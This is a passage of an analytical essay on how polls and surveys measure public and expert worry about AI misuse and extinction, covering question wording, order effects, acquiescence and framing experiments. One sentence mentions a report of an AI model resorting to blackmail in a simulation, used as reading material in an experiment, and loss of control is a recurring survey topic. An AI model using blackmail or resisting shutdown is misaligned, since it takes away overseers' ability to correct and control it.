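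Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) has more detail on misuse. Civiqs, an online polling company, asked members of its panel "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and analysed 4,565 answers from April to August 2025. The most common answers were misinformation and mistakes (21%), malicious use by bad actors (14%), a lack of control and regulation (12%), dependence on AI (11%) and job losses (9%). Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud made up 8%, and so did AI becoming autonomous, a category in which many people mentioned the *Terminator* films.

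Misuse would have come first if Civiqs had combined its category for malicious use with the one that covered impersonating someone to steal money, which is also malicious. Together they come to 22%. That total slightly overstates misuse, because it includes some people who mentioned deepfakes only because they disliked not knowing whether a video was real. However, it leaves out answers about misinformation, some of which may have concerned people who spread it deliberately.

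The question was worded as if AI were unsafe, and Civiqs left out respondents who disagreed or were unsure what to say, so its 14% is a share of those who gave a reason, not of all Americans. Still, these respondents had to come up with their own reasons, and many mentioned criminals. They mostly described familiar threats. Civiqs's summary mentions scammers, hackers, thieves and political propaganda, but no biological or chemical weapons. In one prompted poll from 2023, three-quarters of respondents were reportedly very or extremely concerned about AI-enabled bioweapons. Americans seem to find that danger alarming when a pollster describes it, but don't readily think of it on their own.

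### What AI researchers worry about

AI researchers also mention malicious use much more often than extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from June and July 2024. The team at University College London emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers and had a response rate of 7.6%. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered that question.

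Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came 16th (3.4%). In this study "misuse" means incorrect or inappropriate use, so it includes mistakes as well as deliberate harm. The researchers' example, an answer about AI being "misused in the wrong hands", could just as well have gone under malicious use. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by Karanam, the study's main coder, notes that few of the experts surveyed described a specific misuse or made clear who would be responsible.

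O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and policy. It is good evidence that most of these researchers did not consider existential risk their greatest worry. It doesn't show that the other 97% dismiss it, because the question allowed them only one worry. Similarly, the fact that 89% didn't mention malicious use doesn't show that they think criminals won't use AI.

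Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, but sees fake videos online every day. She might well answer "misinformation", and so might a colleague who considers extinction impossible. Some respondents did rule it out. One wrote that they were worried about how people use much less capable systems, not about a superintelligent AI going rogue. Most answers on the list of examples, such as those about fake news, bias or unemployment, don't show whether the respondent thought extinction was possible.

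When the same researchers selected AI's negative impacts on people's lives from a list in this survey, cybercrime was among their top three. But only 0.9% named fraud and 1.2% security when they answered an open question about their single greatest worry. Cybercrime was much less prominent in the open answers even with the broader category of malicious use included, which shows how much a single open answer can miss.

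Related answers were also spread over several categories. Besides the 3.4% for existential risk, 4.0% concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems follow human values and remain under human control. Another 2.0% named advanced AI, 1.6% safety in general and 1.0% the disempowerment of humans. If no answer was counted in more than one category, the five add up to 12%, slightly more than malicious use. Not everyone in that 12% was thinking of a catastrophe, since one answer under alignment concerned high-stakes decisions by systems whose goals nobody has checked. But Karanam also writes that the 3% figure is incomplete, because more people worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

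The low response rate adds some uncertainty because researchers with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The survey is also more than two years old, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

### Effort, coding and silence

Open-ended questions take more effort to answer than multiple-choice ones because people have to think of an answer and type it. Those who know little about a subject often leave the space blank. In the German study, each additional point on a five-point scale of interest in AI multiplied the odds of naming any issue by 3.8, and each step up on a three-level education scale multiplied them by 1.7. The answers therefore mostly represent people who are interested in AI and relatively well educated. Open-ended surveys also take longer and cost more, which is one reason some of the samples are small.

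Someone then has to sort thousands of answers into categories. Kieslich and colleagues allowed only one category per answer. They counted "ethical issues due to autonomous driving" as ethics. They counted "autonomous driving" as an application, even if the respondent was thinking about whom a car should hit when it can't avoid a crash. Two coders sorted the same 150 answers as a test, and their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This shows that they applied the rules consistently, but other rules could have produced quite different percentages.

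Civiqs's figures understate how many people mentioned each concern, because Civiqs counted each respondent only once, under the concern they expressed most strongly. Pew allowed several categories per person, so a woman who wrote about both scams and machines taking over would have counted under both at Pew but only one at Civiqs.

Researchers have also sorted answers in different ways. Rethink Priorities had the AI model GPT-4o-mini propose and check categories before people reviewed them, and Civiqs also combined AI with human review. The London team tried automatic sorting, found it unhelpful and read all the answers themselves. None of these methods can show whether someone who wrote only "AI" was thinking of a system escaping control or a dictator using AI, because the respondent left that out.

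It is hard to know what to conclude when people don't mention a risk. In 2026, The Argument found that 25% of American voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not list AI among their two most important issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. If the pollsters had asked only about important issues, these people would have looked the same as voters who had never heard of the risk. The German researchers similarly note that people in their study who didn't mention an issue may still be aware of it. They cite an earlier German survey with closed questions, in which the public saw loss of control as one of the main ethical challenges of AI.

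However, people who don't mention a risk don't always have a belief about it. The Existential Risk Observatory also asked its respondents for the probability of extinction, and reports that many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk. It concluded that its open-ended question was the better measure of awareness. Some of these respondents may have had no real opinion, and others may find the danger plausible but hadn't thought of it when they answered the open-ended question. Researchers could partly separate the two groups by asking the same people again a few weeks later and seeing whose answers had changed.

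## How wording, order and information change the answers

People name AI as a danger much more often when a pollster mentions it first, so some of the worry in polls may come from the polling itself. Researchers have tested this by changing the question, the questions before it, or what people read beforehand. Removing an alarming lead-in made no visible difference to the share of Americans concerned about extinction from AI, but changing how people were asked to express a probability changed their estimates of extinction by a factor of several hundred thousand. Reading alarming articles raises concern only moderately.

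### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

YouGov's poll of 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 had three questions. The first was about the likelihood of AI overtaking human intelligence. The second was about a six-month pause on some AI development, and it mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. 46% were concerned, 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not concerned at all and 13% weren't sure.

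Respondents who had just read about profound risks had a fresh reason to be concerned, so an order effect could have inflated the 46%. After feedback on social media and from journalists, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April and changed several things:

- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions.
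- It first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause.
- It asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction.
- It let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, and asked only the others how concerned they were.

One in ten said it was impossible. Concern was again 46% of the whole sample, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

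This is only partly reassuring. Removing the lead-in and letting people rule AI out should both have lowered concern, but asking several questions in a row about the end of humanity could have raised it by about as much, leaving the result at 46%. A small order effect could also have gone unnoticed, because the margin of error for a difference between the polls is about 3 points. To isolate the effect of the lead-in, YouGov would have had to show it to a random half of the respondents in a single poll and change nothing else.

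YouGov did use random assignment for the question about a pause. Each respondent in the second poll saw one of three versions.

| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|
| First poll: technology leaders' fears | 69% | 13% |
| Second poll: no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Second poll: technology leaders' fears | 61% | 19% |
| Second poll: leaders' fears and critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

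YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tested. But with about 330 people per version, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is around 7 points. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out one of 4 or 5 points.

The difference between the two polls is larger. Support for the same wording fell from 69% to 61%, more than chance would usually produce. If thinking about extinction made people want to stop AI, support should have been higher in the second poll, where the question came after those about AI ending humanity. The news may explain the fall, because the first poll took place shortly after the technology leaders published their letter.

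### Alien invasions and acquiescence

AI ranked fifth among the nine threats in the second poll. The table compares that ranking with the one from August 2025, when YouGov let Americans choose up to three causes of extinction they thought most likely.

| Threat | Concerned, April 2023 | Chosen among likeliest causes, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 55% ("nuclear war") |
| World war | 66% | Not listed |
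| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Act of God | 42% | 12% ("a religious apocalypse") |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 22% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | Not listed |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans seriously worry about aliens wiping out humanity. Some respondents probably agreed with whatever they were asked about, or clicked without much thought. If so, the same behavior must have raised the figure for AI somewhat.

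YouGov's results allow a rough estimate of how much careless agreement inflates reported concern. One in ten respondents said they were concerned about all nine threats. If all of them were answering carelessly, removing them would lower concern about AI from 46% to 40% (36 of the remaining 90 people in every 100) and concern about aliens from 25% to 17% (15 of the 90). The true effect could be smaller, since some people do worry about everything, or larger, since someone can agree too readily without agreeing every time.

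The 2025 list is a useful check because respondents could not choose every item. Aliens fell to 2%, behind a zombie apocalypse at 3%, while AI fell to about a third of its earlier figure. Americans evidently take AI more seriously than aliens. But AI also dropped behind asteroids, which had concerned fewer people than AI in 2023. Perhaps people find an asteroid a more believable cause of extinction but feel more uneasy about AI, which is in the news every day and which someone could do something about. The polls were more than two years apart, so opinion may also have changed.

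Comparisons between groups give further evidence that the concern is more than a tendency to agree with survey questions. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If frequent users were just more inclined to agree, they should also have been more concerned about nuclear weapons, but 70% of them were, compared with 69% of those who never used AI tools.

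The evidence on age is less clear. In one survey, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. A similar gap appeared for aliens and asteroids, but not for nuclear weapons or world war, so young adults may have been quicker to express concern about anything unusual. At least part of the age difference is probably real, though, because 21% of adults under 30 and 11% of those 65 and over chose AI from the 2025 list, where respondents could not agree with everything.

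### More concern about a cause than about the outcome

Before the second poll mentioned any causes, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. When it then asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. This makes little sense, because anyone who fears that a particular cause will end the human race should also fear its end. At least 23% of respondents must have expressed concern that nuclear weapons would end humanity after not expressing concern about humanity ending.

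YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. But the fallacy is about probability, while concern also depends partly on how people feel about the cause. Someone can think human extinction too remote to worry about and still be frightened of nuclear weapons. In the same poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers may have seen such an end as God's will and nothing to fear.

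But the answers about probability are also hard to reconcile. 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end in the next thousand years. Some respondents may have expected a nuclear war more than a thousand years from now, but that can hardly explain a gap of 19 points.

The most likely explanation is that a general question leaves people to think of causes themselves, and many don't think of one that worries them. Once YouGov named nuclear weapons, respondents had something specific to picture. Question order may also have contributed, because the general question always came first, just after respondents had considered periods of up to a million years. Either way, a poll that asks only about AI will find more concern than one that asks about extinction without naming a cause.

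Numerical answers can change far more than this. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave participants examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million. The format and the examples changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

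Many people who answer in percentages treat 1% as the smallest number available, although it is a very high probability for the end of humanity. The examples may also have lowered answers by suggesting that tiny numbers were appropriate, so 1 in 15 million isn't necessarily what participants believed. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, quote Karger, the institute's research director: "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He was talking about experienced forecasters, and the problem can only be worse for people who have never made a forecast. The median of 15% that Rethink Priorities found for extinction from AI probably depends just as much on how the question was asked.

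### How 4%, 17% and 46% can all be true

In 2023, three differently worded questions about AI causing human extinction got results that seem to contradict each other. Rethink Priorities found that 4% of Americans considered AI the most likely cause, and YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI causing extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence* (2023) found that 17% of British adults chose AI when they could pick up to three causes. The American figure in August 2025 was 16%.

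Imagine 100 people who answer all three questions:

- 4 think AI is the likeliest cause of extinction;
- 13 put it second or third, which brings the number choosing it among three causes to 17;
- 29 rank it lower but are still concerned about it, which brings the number concerned to 46;
- 54 are unconcerned or unsure.

Nobody in this group has contradicted themselves or changed their mind. Real respondents' answers would not follow such a neat pattern. For instance, someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible might still choose AI as one of the three most likely causes, without being concerned about it.

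The numbers are so far apart because people can be concerned about many things at once. In April 2023, the percentages of people concerned about each of the nine threats add up to 418%, so the average respondent was concerned about 4.2 of them. Among the 83% who were concerned about at least one, the average was five. A person with five concerns has to leave out two when choosing three causes, and four when choosing one. Limiting the choices lowers the percentage for AI more than the percentage for nuclear weapons because fewer people put AI first.

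"Only 4% of Americans fear extinction from AI" and "46% think AI is the greatest threat to humanity" would therefore both be false summaries. The numbers can diverge even further when one question is about policy. In the British poll, 17% chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, but 64% said the government should have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. Those answers are also consistent, since it can be sensible to plan for a disaster one doesn't expect.

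### What alarming news and articles do

The share of Britons choosing AI had also risen sharply, from 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022 to 17%. No other cause on the list had gained since early 2022. *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, British Religion in Numbers' catalogue entry for the poll, gives its dates as 31 May to 1 June 2023 and its sample as 2,076 adults. The Center for AI Safety had just published its statement on extinction. Yet people were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, so the news had apparently changed only which causes they thought of. ChatGPT had also come out since the February 2022 poll, so the rise can't be attributed to the statement alone.

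Concern about AI can fall even as news about it increases. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question about the end of the human race in a November poll of 1,989 American adults, 43% were concerned, down from 46%, and 23% were not concerned at all, up from 17%. In a later poll, YouGov (2024) found that 39% were concerned.

Experiments can separate the effect of information from everything else that happens between two polls. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ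 in subject but not in tone.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect was clear but modest, and there was only weak evidence of it on a ten-point scale in the third experiment. Participants answered right after reading, so some of the effect may have worn off by the next day.

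*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tests whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. Researchers had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. One version used human terms, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made no meaningful difference to 12 of the 13 opinions measured, and the evidence on the last was inconclusive. Reading a few pages that describe AI in human terms evidently doesn't frighten people, though years of such language might.

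A further 97 participants read alarming texts, including an overview of catastrophic risks and a report of a model resorting to blackmail in a simulation. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Their views on loss of control showed no clear change; the average score fell by 0.14 points, in the direction of less worry.

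That fall is misleading, because the statements about control were different before and after the reading. Participants first judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and afterwards judged whether humans might be unable to turn advanced AI off, which is harder to agree with. Scores also fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the four groups that read neutral articles. People who read the alarming texts ended up more worried about control than those groups, by roughly 0.15 to 0.6 points depending on the group. This difference is probably the better estimate of the texts' effect.

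Hearing the arguments at a live event can also change people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026 with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, and then the moderator, Greg Kestin, raised counterarguments and took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimate, 7% lowered it, and the rest didn't change it.

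The audience was unusually worried even before the event, when its median estimate was around 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a median of 5%. People answering the Harvard question were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. The study had no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree, even though they answered anonymously. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

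People who said they had known little about the subject moved the most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher estimate afterwards, and two gave a lower one. Newcomers may well be easier to persuade, but the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who were persuaded might also have rated their earlier knowledge lower because they had just learned how much they hadn't known.

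Results can depend even more on who answers than on what they have read. The Harvard survey used the Center for AI Safety's statement word for word, and 93% of the audience agreed with it before the event. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as some critics fear. They found no consistent evidence that it does. Headlines about existential risk did not make people think AI less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of that capability by 0.18 points out of five. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines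 they had read.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons. The third experiment, which was larger, found a small and statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 points. The simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points, so any such effect is probably small. But the study's title claims somewhat more than these results support.

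Rating scales can also miss distraction, because they let people give every harm a high score. Distraction is a problem when time, money or attention is limited. A participant might rate biased hiring software as seriously as before, but spend less time reading about it and more time reading about superintelligence.

The experiments also don't show what happens in governments and newsrooms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show how institutions set their agendas, fund research and regulate. A minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose which risks to address, which survey participants did not have to do.

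Evidence about institutions would also have to meet a demanding standard. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps, one of which is that talk of existential risk leads to more hype and investment. Even if such talk and investment have both grown, ChatGPT's success may have caused the investment, and the investment may then have increased concern about existential risk. More investment also wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

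### Whether worry leads to action

A message can worry people without making them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked for messages that would get Americans to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The team from the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 people in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Because they had to choose, they couldn't rate every message as persuasive.

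Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents more often chose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is credible, but it only compares the six messages with one another and doesn't show how many people each would persuade. The test also didn't measure whether people took action, such as signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with political action, often seeing retraining as their own responsibility. Jobs could therefore be the most compelling theme and still do little to get people to contact a politician.

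Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty with exponential growth and the risk's lack of connection to their own lives. All three explanations are plausible, but the test can't show whether any of them was the cause. Respondents may have found extinction unlikely. The team wants to mobilise the public and argues for concrete themes, so a replication by researchers without a preferred strategy would be valuable.

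### Whether asking creates the worry

Asking people about extinction clearly produces some answers they would not otherwise have given. Americans expressed more concern about several specific causes of extinction than about extinction itself, and a quarter were concerned about aliens. Probability estimates are especially easy to influence. A result such as "46% are concerned" therefore does not show that 46% were worried before the pollster contacted them.

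There is much less reason to think that a poll leaves people with a worry they didn't have before. Five alarming headlines raised ratings by only about a quarter of a point, and a single question contains far less information. The same question has also produced quite different levels of concern since 2023, and differences between groups that acquiescence can't easily explain, so the answers must partly reflect people's own views. But YouGov, Hoes and Gilardi, and the New York and Boston researchers each measured opinions in a single sitting, which can't show whether a question has a lasting effect. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of a panel about extinction, then asking everyone an open-ended question about AI a month later.

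### Tests of misuse questions

These experiments show much less about misuse. Hoes and Gilardi's category of immediate harms combines deliberate acts, such as making pornographic deepfakes, with biased decisions and job losses. If headlines about extinction had made people worry less about deepfakes and more about jobs, the average might not have changed. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, participants judged whether testing could prevent the use of AI for harmful purposes only after reading the articles, so their answers can't show a change. The researchers also averaged answers about a deliberate misinformation campaign with answers about honest mistakes.

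In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three warned of dangers from technology, including a summary of the case for concern about AI by the researcher Stuart Russell. The fourth, a *Wired* article about blocking malicious use, served as a baseline because it didn't mention existential risk. But an article about misuse could well make readers more worried about AI, in which case comparing the other texts with it would understate their effect.

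The most direct comparison comes from the message test, where messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, even though both described catastrophes and all the messages were similar in length. The weapons messages appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security at the time raised the scores, so the advantage may not last.

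Typical poll questions about misuse could benefit from the checks that YouGov applied to its questions about extinction. AI Impacts, a research group that collects surveys on AI, lists a 2022 poll by the research organisation MITRE and the Harris Poll in which 78% were "concerned about AI being used for malicious intent". People would find it difficult to say no, because "malicious" already means that the use is bad. A respondent who had never connected AI with crime could agree simply because they dislike criminals.

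Pollsters could split their sample to test how much mentioning AI adds to concern about a crime. They could ask half the respondents how concerned they are about criminals using AI to steal from people's bank accounts, and the other half about criminals stealing from people's bank accounts by any means. If both halves gave the same answer, the question would be measuring fear of theft. Pollsters could also include an implausible crime, as YouGov included aliens, to see how many people express concern about anything on the list. They could ask about misuse in general before naming particular kinds, to see whether concern rises as it did when YouGov named nuclear weapons.

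## Why these questions have been rare

Pollsters seldom explain why they left a question out. Some explanations come from survey researchers, who have given them as reasons for their own choices or described them as features of the field. Others are inferences that fit what questionnaires contain but that no pollster has confirmed. The explanations also have to account for uneven coverage. Pollsters have asked about some kinds of misuse since 2018 and quickly took up extinction in the one-off polls of 2023, but they left extinction out of most trackers.

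### Doubts about what the answers mean

Many people have never considered whether AI could end humanity, so a question about it may collect non-attitudes. After its poll of April 2023, Rethink Priorities wrote that the topic was probably new to most respondents and that it still had work to do to make sure its questions drew out real attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions". It had asked the questions anyway. Other pollsters may have left extinction out for this reason, but that is only an inference, and not a very convincing one, because the same objection applies to much of what they did ask. According to Dreksler and colleagues, many surveys assume that respondents are familiar with AI. A pollster who accepts people's opinions on automated welfare decisions, without checking whether they have heard of such decisions, has no special reason to reject their opinions on extinction.

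People who dismiss the danger can often say why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the reasons Americans gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Of these respondents, 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction, 8.8% that people would keep it under control, and 5% that it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough to do harm. Many argued that other threats were more imminent. People can also make up reasons on the spot, but these were at least relevant to the question.

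Unsettled opinion can also be a reason to ask more often, because a pollster who waits until people have made up their minds can't find out how they did so. Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of The Argument, said when discussing its 2026 poll that "the formation of public opinion on AI is literally happening in real time".

Scenarios about superintelligent machines also look speculative, and many researchers prefer to ask about particular technologies. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, explains that it can be hard to ask people meaningfully about AI in general because they interpret it in different ways. The survey therefore asked about 17 specific technologies and described each one. This is a reason to ask concrete questions rather than to avoid frightening subjects, but a questionnaire organised by technology has no obvious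 place for extinction. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) kept the design and added newer technologies, such as general-purpose language models and mental health chatbots.

Biały and colleagues come closer to saying that these questions are rare because the subject is speculative. They did not systematically include studies of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence in their review, and they note that experts still dispute whether such systems are feasible. But they also say that these systems are central to how the public imagines AI and may influence attitudes to existing technology, which is a reason to ask about them.

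Whether a scenario is speculative matters less for an opinion poll than for a forecast. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of whether AI researchers and the public think AI could have experiences, says its forecasts are probably more useful for understanding people's current attitudes than for predicting what the technology will do. The same is true of people's forecasts about extinction.

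Pollsters may also fear that naming extinction suggests it is likely. This is an inference about public polls, but researchers have expressed a similar worry about stories. In *Scary Robots*, Dihal warned that exaggerated fears could keep people from adopting useful systems, such as better medical diagnosis, or lead to misguided regulation. Dihal's team still asked more than a thousand Britons about both frightening and hopeful narratives.

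### The dispute over the survey of AI researchers

AI researchers have argued about whether the questions in a survey of their own field suggested answers to respondents. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It invited about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 took part. The median answer was 5%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that this framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not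 every researcher expects. He argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the questions but wanted a careful analysis of each risk, and doubted that most respondents were doing one.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues renewed the criticism in 2026, objecting that the survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and left no room for other ways of describing risk.

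Katja Grace, AI Impacts' lead researcher, told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fuller reply:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people who dismiss the risk little reason to stay away.
- Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.
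- Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main extinction question, at random. One version specified that people would be unable to control AI, and another set a limit of 100 years. The medians were 5% or 10%.
- About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have left in protest.
- Researchers who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.
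- Policymakers have to act on guesses about AI in any case, and the answers refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried.

This answers the suspicion that only worried researchers took part better than it answers Dietterich's objection. All three versions name extinction and ask for a probability, so comparing them can't show how much naming extinction adds to the estimates. AI Impacts also admits that researchers' predictions are often inconsistent when the framing changes, and that it doesn't know how many respondents had literal extinction in mind.

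Dietterich's complaint about assumptions is weaker for the 5% figure, because none of the three versions of the question tells respondents to assume that anyone will build superhuman AI. The complaint applies to other questions in the survey, and a later result supports it. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side.

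AI Impacts in turn criticises the O'Donovan survey, partly because its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own survey. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 4% apparently includes only the responses that were analysed, while the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. Counting everyone who began, the rates were about 8% for the O'Donovan survey and 15% for AI Impacts.

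Refusals like Dietterich's could bias a survey, but researchers have trouble studying people who won't answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier expert survey about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, in which a conference speaker refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire". The researchers picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them to answer, but only three did. Their answers gave no sign that nonrespondents expected such machines later than respondents did, but three people are too few to settle the question.

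Only part of this dispute carries over to public polls. Dietterich's point about suggestion does, perhaps with more force, since most people have thought less about AI than AI researchers have. It applies directly to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which put a version of AI Impacts' question to an audience at Harvard. Van Erven's complaint also carries over, because pollsters rarely say how AI would wipe out humanity. Sceptics are not the only people who object to the wording of these questions. A reader commenting on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called YouGov's question about concern ambiguous.

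The objection about careful risk analysis doesn't apply to public polls, which measure what people believe, whether or not they have good grounds for it. Readers may take a researcher's estimate of 5%, by contrast, as expert evidence about the risk itself. There is also no sign that the dispute made these questions rarer in public polls. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2023, when pollsters were already asking the public about extinction more often.

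### Where AI surveys came from and what they cost

One well-documented reason is that researchers who study attitudes to AI mostly set out to answer other questions. Biały and colleagues say much of the recent work aims, openly or tacitly, to help organisations deploy AI or to find out what stands in the way. The papers they reviewed use the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, although only about a tenth focus on it. A researcher who wants to know whether patients will accept an AI diagnosis needs to ask about mistakes and privacy, but not about human extinction. Political scientists and economists were interested in automation, which helps explain why so many studies cover jobs.

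Researchers also reuse each other's questions. O'Donovan and colleagues took their lists of possible benefits and harms from 2023 surveys of the British public to compare researchers' views with the public's. That was sensible, but if one team leaves a risk off its list, a team that reuses the list leaves it off too.

People who run tracking surveys have a stronger reason to reuse questions, because changing a question breaks the comparison with earlier years. Our World in Data relies on YouGov's trackers on work and robots' intelligence, which come out twice a year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports Pew Research Center's newest results on general concern about AI and on job losses, both of which Pew had covered before.

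The practice of repeating old questions is documented, but the idea that it has kept extinction out of surveys is an inference. Repeating old questions doesn't prevent anyone from adding new ones, and Dreksler and colleagues recommend combining consistent questions with modules that change. YouGov has asked about extinction so often that the same practice now favours keeping that question. Tracking surveys are also rare in academic research. Only one of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed reported more than two rounds of the same survey.

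Cost can keep open-ended questions out of large surveys. Rethink Priorities was asked to include one about the causes of extinction in Pulse, its large-scale survey, but reports that this wasn't feasible because open answers take too much time, and therefore money, in a large study. It asked the question in its separate 2024 British survey instead.

A multiple-choice question about extinction costs much less, so money explains its absence only in that each question takes space from another. Pollsters can fit in more questions by putting each one to a random part of the sample. AI Impacts sent most of its questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which widened the margins of error. Long-term funding is a harder problem. Dreksler and colleagues note that trackers rarely have secure funding for years ahead, so a pollster who adds a good question may not be able to repeat it.

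### Why misuse goes missing

Most of the doubts about extinction questions hardly apply to misuse. Criminals already use AI for fraud, so the subject isn't speculative, and few people would feel silly mentioning it. Two other reasons better explain why questions about misuse have been rare, though both are inferences.

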